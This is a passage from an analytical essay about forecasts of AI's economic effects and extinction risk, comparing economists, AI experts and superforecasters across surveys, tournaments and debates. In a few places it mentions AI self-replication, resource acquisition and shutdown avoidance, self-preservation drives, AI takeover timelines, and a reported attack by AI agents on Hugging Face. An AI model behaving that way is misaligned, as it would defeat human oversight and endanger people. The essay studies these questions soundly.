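AI counts as having an ability only if it performs as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The descriptions leave out how widely people use AI, since laws or habits could delay adoption.

The participants then forecast the American economy in 2030 and 2050. They gave both their overall expectations and conditional forecasts, which assume that a stated scenario comes true. If economists and AI specialists disagree only because they have different AI systems in mind, their conditional forecasts should be closer together than their overall ones.

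### What each group expects

On average, economists gave rapid progress a probability of 14.0%, moderate progress 47.4% and slow progress 38.6%. The first row below shows averages and the others show medians:

| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of moderate or rapid progress | 61% | 62% | 55% | 59% |
| Yearly growth, 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
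| Yearly growth if progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| 10th to 90th percentile if progress is rapid | 1.0–7.0% | 2.3–9.3% | 1.0–7.0% | 2.5–7.1% |
| Labour force participation, 2050 | 58.3% | 60.0% | 58.2% | 60.0% |
| Participation if progress is rapid | 55.0% | 54.0% | 54.6% | 57.7% |

Economists' and AI experts' growth forecasts differ by half a percentage point overall, but by 1.8 points when both groups assume rapid AI progress by 2030. At the two rapid-progress forecasts, 3.5% and 5.3% a year, the economy would double in about 20 and 13 years respectively. This wider gap counts against the idea that the groups disagree only about how capable AI will be.

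The evidence is weaker than it looks because the scenarios describe AI in 2030, so respondents could imagine very different AI in 2045. This matters less for growth in 2025–2029, where economists and AI experts differ by only 0.4 percentage points under rapid progress (3.3% and 3.7%). Economists have the lowest growth forecast of the four groups if progress is rapid, as the training hypothesis predicts. But superforecasters, who share no particular degree, are closer to the economists than to the AI experts, and the range of forecasts within each group is several times as wide as the gap between the groups.

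Economists and AI specialists barely differ in their forecasts about work. Labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6% in January 2025. Economists expect it to fall to 55.0% by 2050 if AI progress is rapid and 59.2% if it is slow. The difference of 4.2 points is about 11 million people in today's population, which Karger and colleagues round down to 10 million jobs lost to AI. The economists are very unsure of the rapid-progress forecast, with a range from 45.5% to 61%. The yearly rate was last below 60% in the 1960s, when far fewer women had paid work.

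AI experts expect faster growth under rapid progress than economists do, but they also expect less of it to reach workers. They think labour's share of output will fall from 55% to 40% by 2050, while economists forecast a fall to 45%. They also forecast a lower median household income, $95,000 compared with the economists' $100,000.

No group's median forecast comes near the 30% growth in some models of automated labour. If growth matched the economists' forecasts for rapid progress, output in 2050 would be 25% higher than in their overall forecast. In the weak-link formula with σ = 0.5, automating 11% of tasks would be enough to raise output by that much.

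### The economists' reasons

The participants also explained their forecasts in writing. Karger and colleagues used a language model to sort the explanations by theme and checked the results by hand.

Economists most often explained their forecasts of modest growth by saying that new technology spreads slowly and unevenly. They compared AI to electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity. Some expected an ageing population, lower immigration, trade wars or climate change to cancel part of the gain. Others mentioned how long it takes to build power plants and data centres. Karger and colleagues also report that some economists doubted a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none has.

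A few economists did consider extreme outcomes. Some listed existential risk, war and social collapse among the things that could reduce GDP under rapid AI progress. Participants with unusually high growth forecasts wrote about scientific breakthroughs, or doubted that American GDP would still be a meaningful measure. Some wondered whether GDP would include production in outer space.

Most of these reasons concern how economies absorb technology and could come from an economics course. But Narayanan and Kapoor, who are computer scientists, rely on the same history of electrification, so the argument is not unique to economists.

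### Disagreement about AI or about economics

Tom Cunningham, who later co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, argued in October 2025 that forecasters' disagreements are mostly about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues quote his conclusion that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". This fits the published models fairly well, since Acemoglu's small estimate and the models of explosive growth use related theory but assume very different AI. Earlier that month, in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, Cunningham (2025) listed needs that kept coming up at a conference, starting with more forecasts of economic impacts.

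Karger and colleagues tested his claim by dividing up the variance of the forecasts, which measures how far the possible outcomes spread around their average. They illustrate the method with two imaginary forecasters:

| | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Growth otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 40% | 8.0% | 2.0% |
| Forecaster B | 10% | 6.0% | 2.4% |

Both forecasters are also unsure about growth within each scenario, with a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 0.9 points if progress is rapid and 0.6 otherwise. Combining all their possible outcomes gives a total variance of 6.05.

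To isolate disagreement about which scenario will arrive, the method gives each scenario a single growth rate, the average across forecasters. This is 7.6% for rapid progress and 2.24% otherwise. (A's 8% counts for more in the 7.6% because A thinks rapid progress is four times as likely.) With these rates and their own probabilities, A would expect growth of 4.38% and B 2.78%. The variance of those two numbers is about 0.65, or 11% of the total. Similar steps give the other parts:

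| Source of variance | Two-forecaster example | Economists, growth in 2025–2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Each forecaster's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 7.8% | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 3.1% | 16.1% |
| Each forecaster's uncertainty about which scenario will arrive | 78% | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will arrive | 11% | 0.3% |

A and B disagree mainly about the AI, as Cunningham would expect. The real economists are mostly uncertain, and 98% of their disagreement is about growth within a given scenario.

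Economists still disagree about AI progress. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7% or less, and a quarter gave it 20% or more. This disagreement has little effect on their growth forecasts because they expect rapid progress to add only about one percentage point to growth. If an economist's probability of rapid progress rises from 10% to 40%, the growth forecast rises by about 0.3 points. Karger and colleagues therefore seem to be right about economists' forecasts for 2030.

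Some of the 16.1% comes from disagreement about things other than AI, though. Two economists who think AI will make no difference would still add to it if they expected 2% and 3% growth because they disagree about immigration. The figure also includes disagreement over whether AI progress will be slow or moderate, since the calculation treats those two scenarios as one. A quarter of the economists give slow progress less than a 17% chance, and a quarter give it more than 60%. But the economists' median growth forecasts for the two scenarios are only 0.6 percentage points apart, so this disagreement probably accounts for no more than 1 or 2% of the variance.

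The calculation is a worse test of the forecasts for 2050. Bayesian Investor, a blogger and superforecaster who took part, explains why in *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026). The blogger expects AI and robots to replace most human labour in the 2030s whether progress up to 2030 is moderate or rapid. Someone else might accept the same scenario for 2030 but expect AI to stall soon afterwards. The two would disagree about AI progress, but the calculation would count this as disagreement about economic effects. The blogger also doubts that anyone can separate the two questions so far ahead, because AI that can run new companies would change how fast AI spreads.

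Participants may also have pictured different AI even in 2030, because each scenario combines progress in thinking with progress in robotics. Karger and colleagues think this had a limited effect, since most participants who departed from the descriptions did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics.

Another problem is that Karger and colleagues cap growth at 10% when they calculate the variance, to stop a few extreme forecasts from dominating it. A forecast of 30% growth therefore counts the same as a forecast of 10%, which hides disagreement about explosive growth. Cunningham could still be right about forecasts for 2050, and about people with more extreme views than those in this sample.

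Karger and colleagues repeat the calculation with economists and AI experts together, which allows a comparison that the figures for economists alone do not. For growth in 2045–2049, the standard deviation is 2.17 points among economists, 2.29 among AI experts and 2.24 in the combined group. If the two professions expected very different growth, the combined standard deviation would be larger than either group's own. A half-point gap between the groups accounts for only about 1% of the combined variance.

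### Who answered

Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and 147 of them (about 3%) finished the survey. They later removed 26 who did not meet their criteria. The response rate was even lower in the AI industry, where 30 people from a list of about 2,200 took part. Bayesian Investor suspects that the employees who saw the least impact from AI were the ones willing to take time away from their work. If so, the survey makes the AI industry's views look closer to economists' views than they are.

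The economists were not typical of their profession either. Nearly all had published on AI, economic growth or technological change, so they had probably already met the arguments for fast growth. Byrnes's complaint was about the effect of ordinary economics courses on people, which might be weaker among specialists. The participants were also younger and more European than the economists on the invitation list, but the main results changed little when Karger and colleagues adjusted for experience and region.

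The survey's web page also prominently displayed past values of each statistic, and Karger and colleagues say the forecasters may have stayed too close to them. Starting everyone from the same chart, with growth at 2.4%, would make the professions' forecasts look more alike. Not everyone stayed close to past values, however. In a similar survey, the Bayesian Investor blogger, who gave rapid progress a 49% chance, forecast growth of 32% a year from 2030 to 2050.

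### Polls of prominent economists

Only two of the 69 economists came from the list of well-known names, which included Nobel laureates. The University of Chicago's Clark Center regularly polls well-known economists, but it asks them whether they agree with a statement rather than to make a forecast. In 2025 it asked whether AI would substantially raise growth or unemployment over the next decade. According to Karger and colleagues' summary, most of the panel agreed that AI would raise productivity but were unsure by how much.

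In early 2026 the centre asked how AI would affect inflation and the neutral interest rate, the rate that neither speeds up the economy nor slows it down. Almost 60% of 45 economists thought AI would lower both by less than 0.2 percentage points over two years, according to American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish*. This answer could reflect doubt about AI, but some economists who expect an AI boom would also give it, because under the Ramsey rule faster growth raises interest rates. Kevin Warsh, the nominee to head the Federal Reserve, had argued that AI would allow lower rates.

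Many prominent economists have since called for more attention to AI. The statement that Cowen signed in July 2026 says that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time. It had more than 200 signatories at first, including 16 Nobel laureates, and almost 2,000 within days, according to Axios. In *We are driving in the fog*, Lichtenberg (2026) quotes one of its organisers, the economist Anton Korinek, as finding it "extraordinarily difficult to anticipate what will happen next". Because the statement is about what may happen, even an economist who gives rapid progress a 14% chance could sign it. The signatories were also self-selected, so their number is a poor guide to what economists in general believe.

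### A panel with computer scientists

Half of the AI experts in the survey by Karger and colleagues work on policy, and the industry group includes people who apply AI as well as those who build it. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by several of the same researchers, provides a better comparison for the training hypothesis. LEAP has surveyed its members monthly since June 2025. At launch, it had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists, 119 policy specialists, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. More than half of the computer scientists and most of the economists were professors.

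After three rounds of questions, the organisers compared every pair of professions on each forecast about AI progress. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 were statistically significant at the 5% level. The organisers concluded that computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals did not differ systematically.

That conclusion is slightly too strong, because LEAP rules out a large divide between the professions but not a modest one. Chance alone would produce about 20 significant results, and it is hard to say how unusual the observed 32 is, because the same people answered many related questions. With about 70 people in each group, a standard test would also miss a gap of a third of a standard deviation roughly half the time.

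Individual experts disagree much more. LEAP asked experts for the chance that AI will substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of unsolved problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of them gave at least 81%, and a quarter gave 30% or less. The heads of AI companies also differ widely from the panel. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in May 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, while the median expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030. A technical background is unlikely to explain the leaders' expectations, since employees of AI companies on the panel do not come close to sharing them.

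### A vote share reported as a probability

LEAP's organisers corrected one of their best-known results. They had reported that the average expert gave rapid progress by 2030 a 23% chance, based on a question with three scenarios similar to those above. But the question asked what percentage of LEAP's members would choose each scenario in December 2030. Someone certain that the panel will split 20% slow, 60% moderate and 20% rapid would answer 20% for the rapid scenario, even though they believe it has no chance of getting the most votes.

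A reader pointed this out on a forum, and titotal, the critic of *AI 2027*, published a full explanation. The organisers changed their report to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. This correction does not affect the comparison of professions, but it means the 23% can't be compared with the 14% from the survey of economists. The 14% is a probability, specifically that the rapid description will fit best, not that everything in it will come true.

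### Timelines in 2026

LEAP's members answered questions about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026. To count as AGI, a system had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert's date is 2050 and the median superforecaster's is 2047. The experts' figures imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050.

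Superforecasters also expected faster progress than the experts on a narrower question, when AI will complete software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, with 80% reliability. Their median date was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public. In the panel's first three rounds, superforecasters had usually predicted slower progress than the experts when the two groups differed. Their caution seems to respond to evidence, so it is unlikely to reflect a fixed difference in how the groups think.

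The Forecasting Research Institute also asked how important AI will be by 2040. Experts gave an 11% chance that it will rank with the rise of humans, the top level of the scale, and superforecasters gave 8.5%. The scale measures only the size of the effect, so a utopia and a catastrophe would get the same score. The published summary combines all the experts, so it does not show whether economists answered differently from computer scientists.

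### The missing question about catastrophe

LEAP compared professions using questions about AI progress, science and adoption. Its organisers planned later rounds on harmful incidents and AI safety, but they tend to study catastrophic risks in separate projects with participants who know the particular risk well.

Growth forecasts can't replace a direct question about extinction risk. Karger and colleagues asked each participant for a median, a 10th percentile and a 90th percentile forecast of growth and employment. An economist who thought there was a 5% chance of extinction could have given the same three numbers as one who thought there was none.

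## Forecasting tournaments and structured debates on AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, asked about extinction directly in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the others were experts, including published AI researchers, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and people who study existential risk at think tanks. The published results compare specialists with skilled generalists and give no separate figures for economists, so they cannot isolate the effect of studying economics.

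### The 2022 tournament

According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the hope was that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would together produce good estimates. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first forecast alone. Superforecasters and experts then discussed the questions online in separate groups. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and everyone debated again and submitted new forecasts.

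Forecasting tournaments normally reward accuracy, but nobody could be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction by 2100. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already identified slow feedback as a reason ordinary tournaments suit the subject badly. The organisers therefore also asked participants to predict each other's forecasts. They paid bonuses to people who did this accurately and also wrote persuasive explanations, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Someone who puts a risk at 5% but expects the typical superforecaster to say 0.5% can report both numbers honestly, and the organisers can check the second one straight away.

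Participants who were good at predicting other participants' estimates gave lower estimates of every risk. This may be a sign of good judgment, but it could also arise partly because people tend to use their own opinions as a guide to other people's. If most participants give low estimates, those who also give low estimates will predict the others better.

The median estimates for AI appear in Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*:

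| Outcome by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

The AI experts' estimate of the chance of extinction from AI is about eight times the superforecasters'. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noticed a similar gap for nuclear war, where experts put the chance of extinction at 0.55% and superforecasters at 0.074%, a ratio of 7.4. Learning to see AI as an agent would not explain the nuclear gap, because nobody models nuclear weapons as agents with goals. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons. This looks more like a general difference in how readily people expect disaster than something specific to the study of AI.

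Selection could easily produce such a difference. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which many people work on existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Another reader pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas.

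People also have trouble stating very small probabilities. In one survey, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when asked for odds ("1 in X") instead of percentages. An employee of the institute expected the format to affect the tournament's participants less, which seems likely. But even a tenfold effect would be larger than the gap between the two groups.

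### Four months of argument

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (*International Journal of Forecasting*) that neither side of the debate materially changed the other's views. They think this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence impartially, but less so if people look for support for what they already believe when events are unlikely to embarrass them soon. As evidence, they note that strong believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried the other participants were.

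The second observation counts against the believers. The first is weaker evidence, because someone who sincerely thinks that current AI is fairly harmless but superintelligence will be dangerous would make the same forecasts.

Participants also faced practical obstacles. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten their own reasoning. Another wanted to set up calls and doubted that comment threads were adequate. Scott Alexander, whom Rosenberg and colleagues quote, suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before and had too little time to absorb them alongside a dozen other questions.

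### Eleven sceptics and eleven worriers

Rosenberg and colleagues ran an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023 to find out whether better conversations would help. In this format, people who disagree work together to find out why. In the tournament, the eleven sceptics (nine superforecasters and two experts) had all given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended some of them.

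The sceptics read a series of essays on why this might be the most important century, and most attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with somebody from the other side, and each tried to summarise the other's view.

Rosenberg and colleagues mainly asked whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They defined this as extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years that leaves fewer than a million people or a world output below $1 trillion a year. A future in which AIs ran everything and people survived in large numbers would not count, though many people who worry about losing control of AI would call it a catastrophe.

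| | Sceptics | Concerned participants |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median estimate at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001–2% | 2.4–55% |
| Median hours of work | 80 | 31 |

At the end, every sceptic was still less worried than every concerned participant. Six of the concerned participants had lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because of how governments and the public were reacting. GPT-4 had just come out, and officials were taking the risk more seriously than these three had expected. So the arguments probably changed people's estimates even less than the table suggests.

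Misunderstanding explains little of the disagreement. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked each side for the other's best arguments, the answers closely matched what the other side had written. Both sides knew that the sceptics thought killing everyone would be very hard, and that the concerned participants thought nobody knew how to align a powerful AI. Sceptics stressed how many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. One concerned participant replied that survival also requires many things to go right. The same choice, between counting what must go wrong and counting what must go right, separates Carlsmith's calculation from ones that add up the paths to survival.

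The division between sceptics and concerned participants does not closely match any kind of expertise. Two of the sceptics were experts, and several of the concerned participants had strong public records of accurate short-run forecasts. But the organisers picked people for their opinions, so the collaboration cannot show how common sceptical experts or concerned people with strong forecasting records are.

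### Questions that might change their minds

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 events that could happen, most of them by 2030, and that might lead someone to revise their estimate. They tested 33 of these with forecasts that took about ten minutes each, and four in more detail. The table gives the median answers for some of these events. Before considering the events, the median sceptic's estimate was 0.1% and the median concerned participant's was 25%.

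| Event (by 2030 unless stated) | Chance of event: sceptics | Chance of event: concerned | Risk if it happens: sceptics | Risk if it happens: concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 25% | 1% | 25% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 5% | 30% | 1% | 28% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 3% | 20% | 0.1% | 6% |
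| Most people who have thought carefully about alignment agree on a solution in theory | 5% | 5% | 0.1% | 2% |
| US growth averages at least 4% a year | 10% | 25% | 0.1% | 25% |
| Economic growth exceeds 15% in some year before 2070 | 2% | 43% | 0.5% | 26% |

The two sides remain far apart even when they assume the same event, which suggests that they disagree about more than what AI will be able to do. If evaluators found that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, the concerned group's median risk estimate would still be 25 times that of the sceptics.

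That finding was still the best question for reducing disagreement. A typical pair shows how. Blake, a sceptic, started at 0.2%, and Yael, who was concerned, at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. (Both names are aliases.) If evaluators found these abilities, Blake would move to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, and the gap would grow to 30.3 points. If they didn't, Yael would fall to 19.4%, Blake would hardly move, and the gap would shrink to 19.2. Blake and Yael gave the finding a 15% and a 31.5% chance, which Rosenberg and colleagues combine into about 22%. The expected gap is then

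0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6

or about 5% less than before. (They give 21.48, which seems to apply a percentage from a logarithmic measure to an ordinary gap.) Most of the expected agreement comes from the possibility that nothing alarming happens and the concerned participants relax.

Arithmetic partly explains these small effects. A person's estimate today has to equal the average of the estimates they expect to have later, so someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to ever raising that estimate to 1%. The concerned participants' estimates could change more, but they expected most events to be ambiguous. If an evaluator discovered dangerous abilities by 2030, some would worry more because AI was advancing quickly, while others would worry less because the evaluator had found the abilities in time.

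The sceptics mostly wanted to see AI do something dangerous. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is closer to that than anything they had seen in 2023. It does not by itself settle the question about evaluators, which requires all three abilities.

The rows on growth are relevant to economists. A few years of 4% growth would not change the median estimate on either side. Some participants noted that America had grown at a similar rate in the late 1990s. The question about 15% growth was the most informative for the concerned participants, but learning the answer would, on average, widen the gap between the two sides. The sceptics gave 15% growth a 2% chance, so these mostly non-specialist forecasters were at least as doubtful of explosive growth as most economists are.

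For both groups, the most informative question about the years before 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics would change their minds if superforecasters did, but not if alignment researchers did. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably reasonable, since trusted people who changed their minds would presumably have learned something. It also suggests that members of a profession could share a view of AI that no course taught them, because each waits for the others to change their minds first.

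### The next thousand years

The two sides' forecasts were much closer over longer periods. Both expected AI to beat people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years: extinction caused by AI, a 50% fall in population because of misaligned AI, and average well-being below 4 out of 10 because of AI. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that at least one would happen, and the concerned participants gave 40%.

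If the sceptics' 30% were spread evenly over the millennium, about 2.3% would fall before 2100, about 19 times their final estimate for an existential catastrophe. The wider definition accounts for some of that difference. The agreement may also be less complete than it looks, since one person could be thinking of misery and another of extinction.

The median sceptic predicted that AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant predicted 2045. One sceptic said that his view of the risk would differ substantially for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. Many sceptics considered their own estimates worryingly high. One argued that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of losing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policies.

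The sides also placed the burden of proof differently. The sceptics expected the world to keep changing slowly, as it usually does, and wanted evidence before they gave up that expectation. The concerned participants noted that many large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived, and wanted a reason to think that people would fare better against something more intelligent. They also trusted theoretical arguments with several steps more than the sceptics did, who thought such arguments were a poor way to forecast.

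This resembles the contrast between economists who want data and theorists who reason about agents, but most of the sceptics took part because of their forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute lists as an open question whether trust in long theoretical arguments comes from professional training, personality or something else. It noticed that the sceptics tended to spend longer on each question and meet their deadlines, which suggests a difference in conscientiousness, but nobody gave the participants a personality test.

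### How the forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, events had settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the answers with what happened. Four of the questions concerned AI's performance on tests:

| Test | Chance experts gave the actual result | Chance superforecasters gave it |
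|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, about five years before the experts' median forecast of 2030 and ten years before the superforecasters' median of 2035.

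The four tests aren't independent, because language models improved faster than people expected and this raised all the scores together. Multiplying the ratios in the four rows suggests that the results were about 65 times as likely on the experts' view as on the superforecasters', but the combined evidence may be closer in strength to that of a single row, a factor of two to four.

Despite this, the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. In 2024, machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. The experts expected faster technological progress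 than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on green technology.

Superforecasters and experts easily beat educated members of the public. But individual superforecasters and experts did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumes nothing will change and one that assumes current trends will continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but still did not clearly beat the trend formula.

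### Why short-run accuracy may not carry over

The Forecasting Research Institute found no link between participants' accuracy on the settled questions and their beliefs about extinction. The most accurate participants were not consistently more or less worried than the others.

This is not very surprising. The formula that assumes no change did well because many of the short-run questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. The same formula gives extinction a probability of zero. A forecaster can therefore earn an excellent record by assuming no change, even though someone who assumes this could never anticipate the first event of its kind. Most evidence on superforecasters' skill comes from geopolitical questions that closed within two years.

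Surviving another decade would do little to show which estimate of extinction risk is more accurate. If the risk is spread evenly from 2022 to 2100, a 3% chance of extinction implies a 99.6% chance of surviving the first ten years, and a 0.38% chance implies a 99.95% chance.

Someone who thinks the experts and superforecasters are equally likely to be right about extinction would average their forecasts and get 1.7%. If the AI tests led that person to think the experts three times as likely to be right as the superforecasters, the estimate would rise to 2.3%. But this increase assumes that whoever understands the pace of AI also understands whether it would kill people. That is doubtful, because in the 2023 collaboration the two sides agreed that powerful AI would arrive this century and still differed by a factor of more than 150 on the danger.

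Fast progress gives sceptics a reason to raise their risk estimates if they thought 2100 was too soon for dangerous AI, but not if they relied on the difficulty of killing everybody. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress, so forecasts may need further correction.

According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants stopped updating their forecasts, including their extinction estimates, on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, and the collaboration ended in May 2023. Superforecasters seem to have changed their view of when AGI will arrive since the tournament. In 2022 they gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while the experts gave 9%. In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, the superforecasters'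 median date for AGI was three years earlier than the experts'. That survey used a different definition of AGI and different questions, and an earlier date for AGI does not show how likely superforecasters now think it is that AI will kill everyone.

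## Studies of the reasons experts give

AI researchers disagree about AI risk despite having similar training, so training alone does not determine how people judge it. Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for work on the same kind of neural networks. Yet according to Growiec and Prettner, LeCun puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0% and Hinton puts it at about 50%. A few researchers have looked for a better predictor than profession, either by asking experts how they picture AI or by analysing the arguments they make in public.

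### The spread within one profession

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, runs the largest surveys of AI researchers. It published the fourth in September 2026, using responses it collected in December 2024. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. People at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because they publish less than they used to.

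Respondents to the survey estimated how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median estimate was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalysed the answers that 1,321 researchers gave in 2023. The answers had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, and the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%. If economists' answers were just as spread out but averaged five percentage points lower, a person's profession would account for about 1% of the variance.

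The wording of the question can matter more than that. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart, who ran the 2023 edition with several colleagues, found that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, depending on the version of the question. One version asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI. That covers fewer cases than the general question, so the answers should have been lower, but the median was 10%, twice the median for the general question. The mention of control may have led some respondents to picture AI as an agent.

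In another study, only 3% of more than 4,000 AI researchers named existential risk when asked an open-ended question about their main concern, according to Portfolio. This can be consistent with the estimates of extinction risk in other surveys, since someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about fake news.

AI researchers disagree about policy too. In the 2024 responses, 34% wanted AI to develop faster over the next five years, 34% more slowly, and 29% at the current pace. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. Opinion may well have shifted, but the surveys asked different questions.

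### Tool or agent

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked experts how they picture AI. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and got 111 responses. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers, mostly from the Cambridge fellowship programme where Field did the study. He defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

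Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and their answers were correlated. People who expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that we can always turn them off and that catastrophic risks are overstated, and they tended to want AGI sooner. People who expected AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control tended to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Field calls the two outlooks "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent", a contrast close to the one between the economists' model and the decision theorists'.

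The average ratings for four of the statements were:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

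Academics and people in industry gave similar answers. The safety researchers were much more worried than either group, but only slightly more inclined to expect self-preservation drives. Apart from the size of the risk, they differed most from the others on whether the off switch would work. The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements, so these figures are rough.

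Field did not test whether a person's picture of AI predicts their risk judgment better than their job does. His description of the tool outlook also includes the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, which is itself a risk judgment. A fair test would leave that belief out of the description and measure how well the remaining beliefs predict it.

It is also unclear whether there are two separate groups of people, although Growiec and Prettner cite the survey as evidence of "two polarized camps". The same correlations would appear if opinions ranged smoothly from one outlook to the other, with most people somewhere in the middle.

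### Concepts and worry

Field also asked respondents how well they knew certain terms. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with different goals would seek the same means. In the survey, 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. (The abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.) A third were that unfamiliar with the alignment problem. But specialists often don't know each other's vocabulary, and 41% were that unfamiliar with Markov random fields, a standard tool in machine learning. Some respondents evidently knew the idea of instrumental convergence without the name, since 51% of the sample expected self-preservation drives to emerge.

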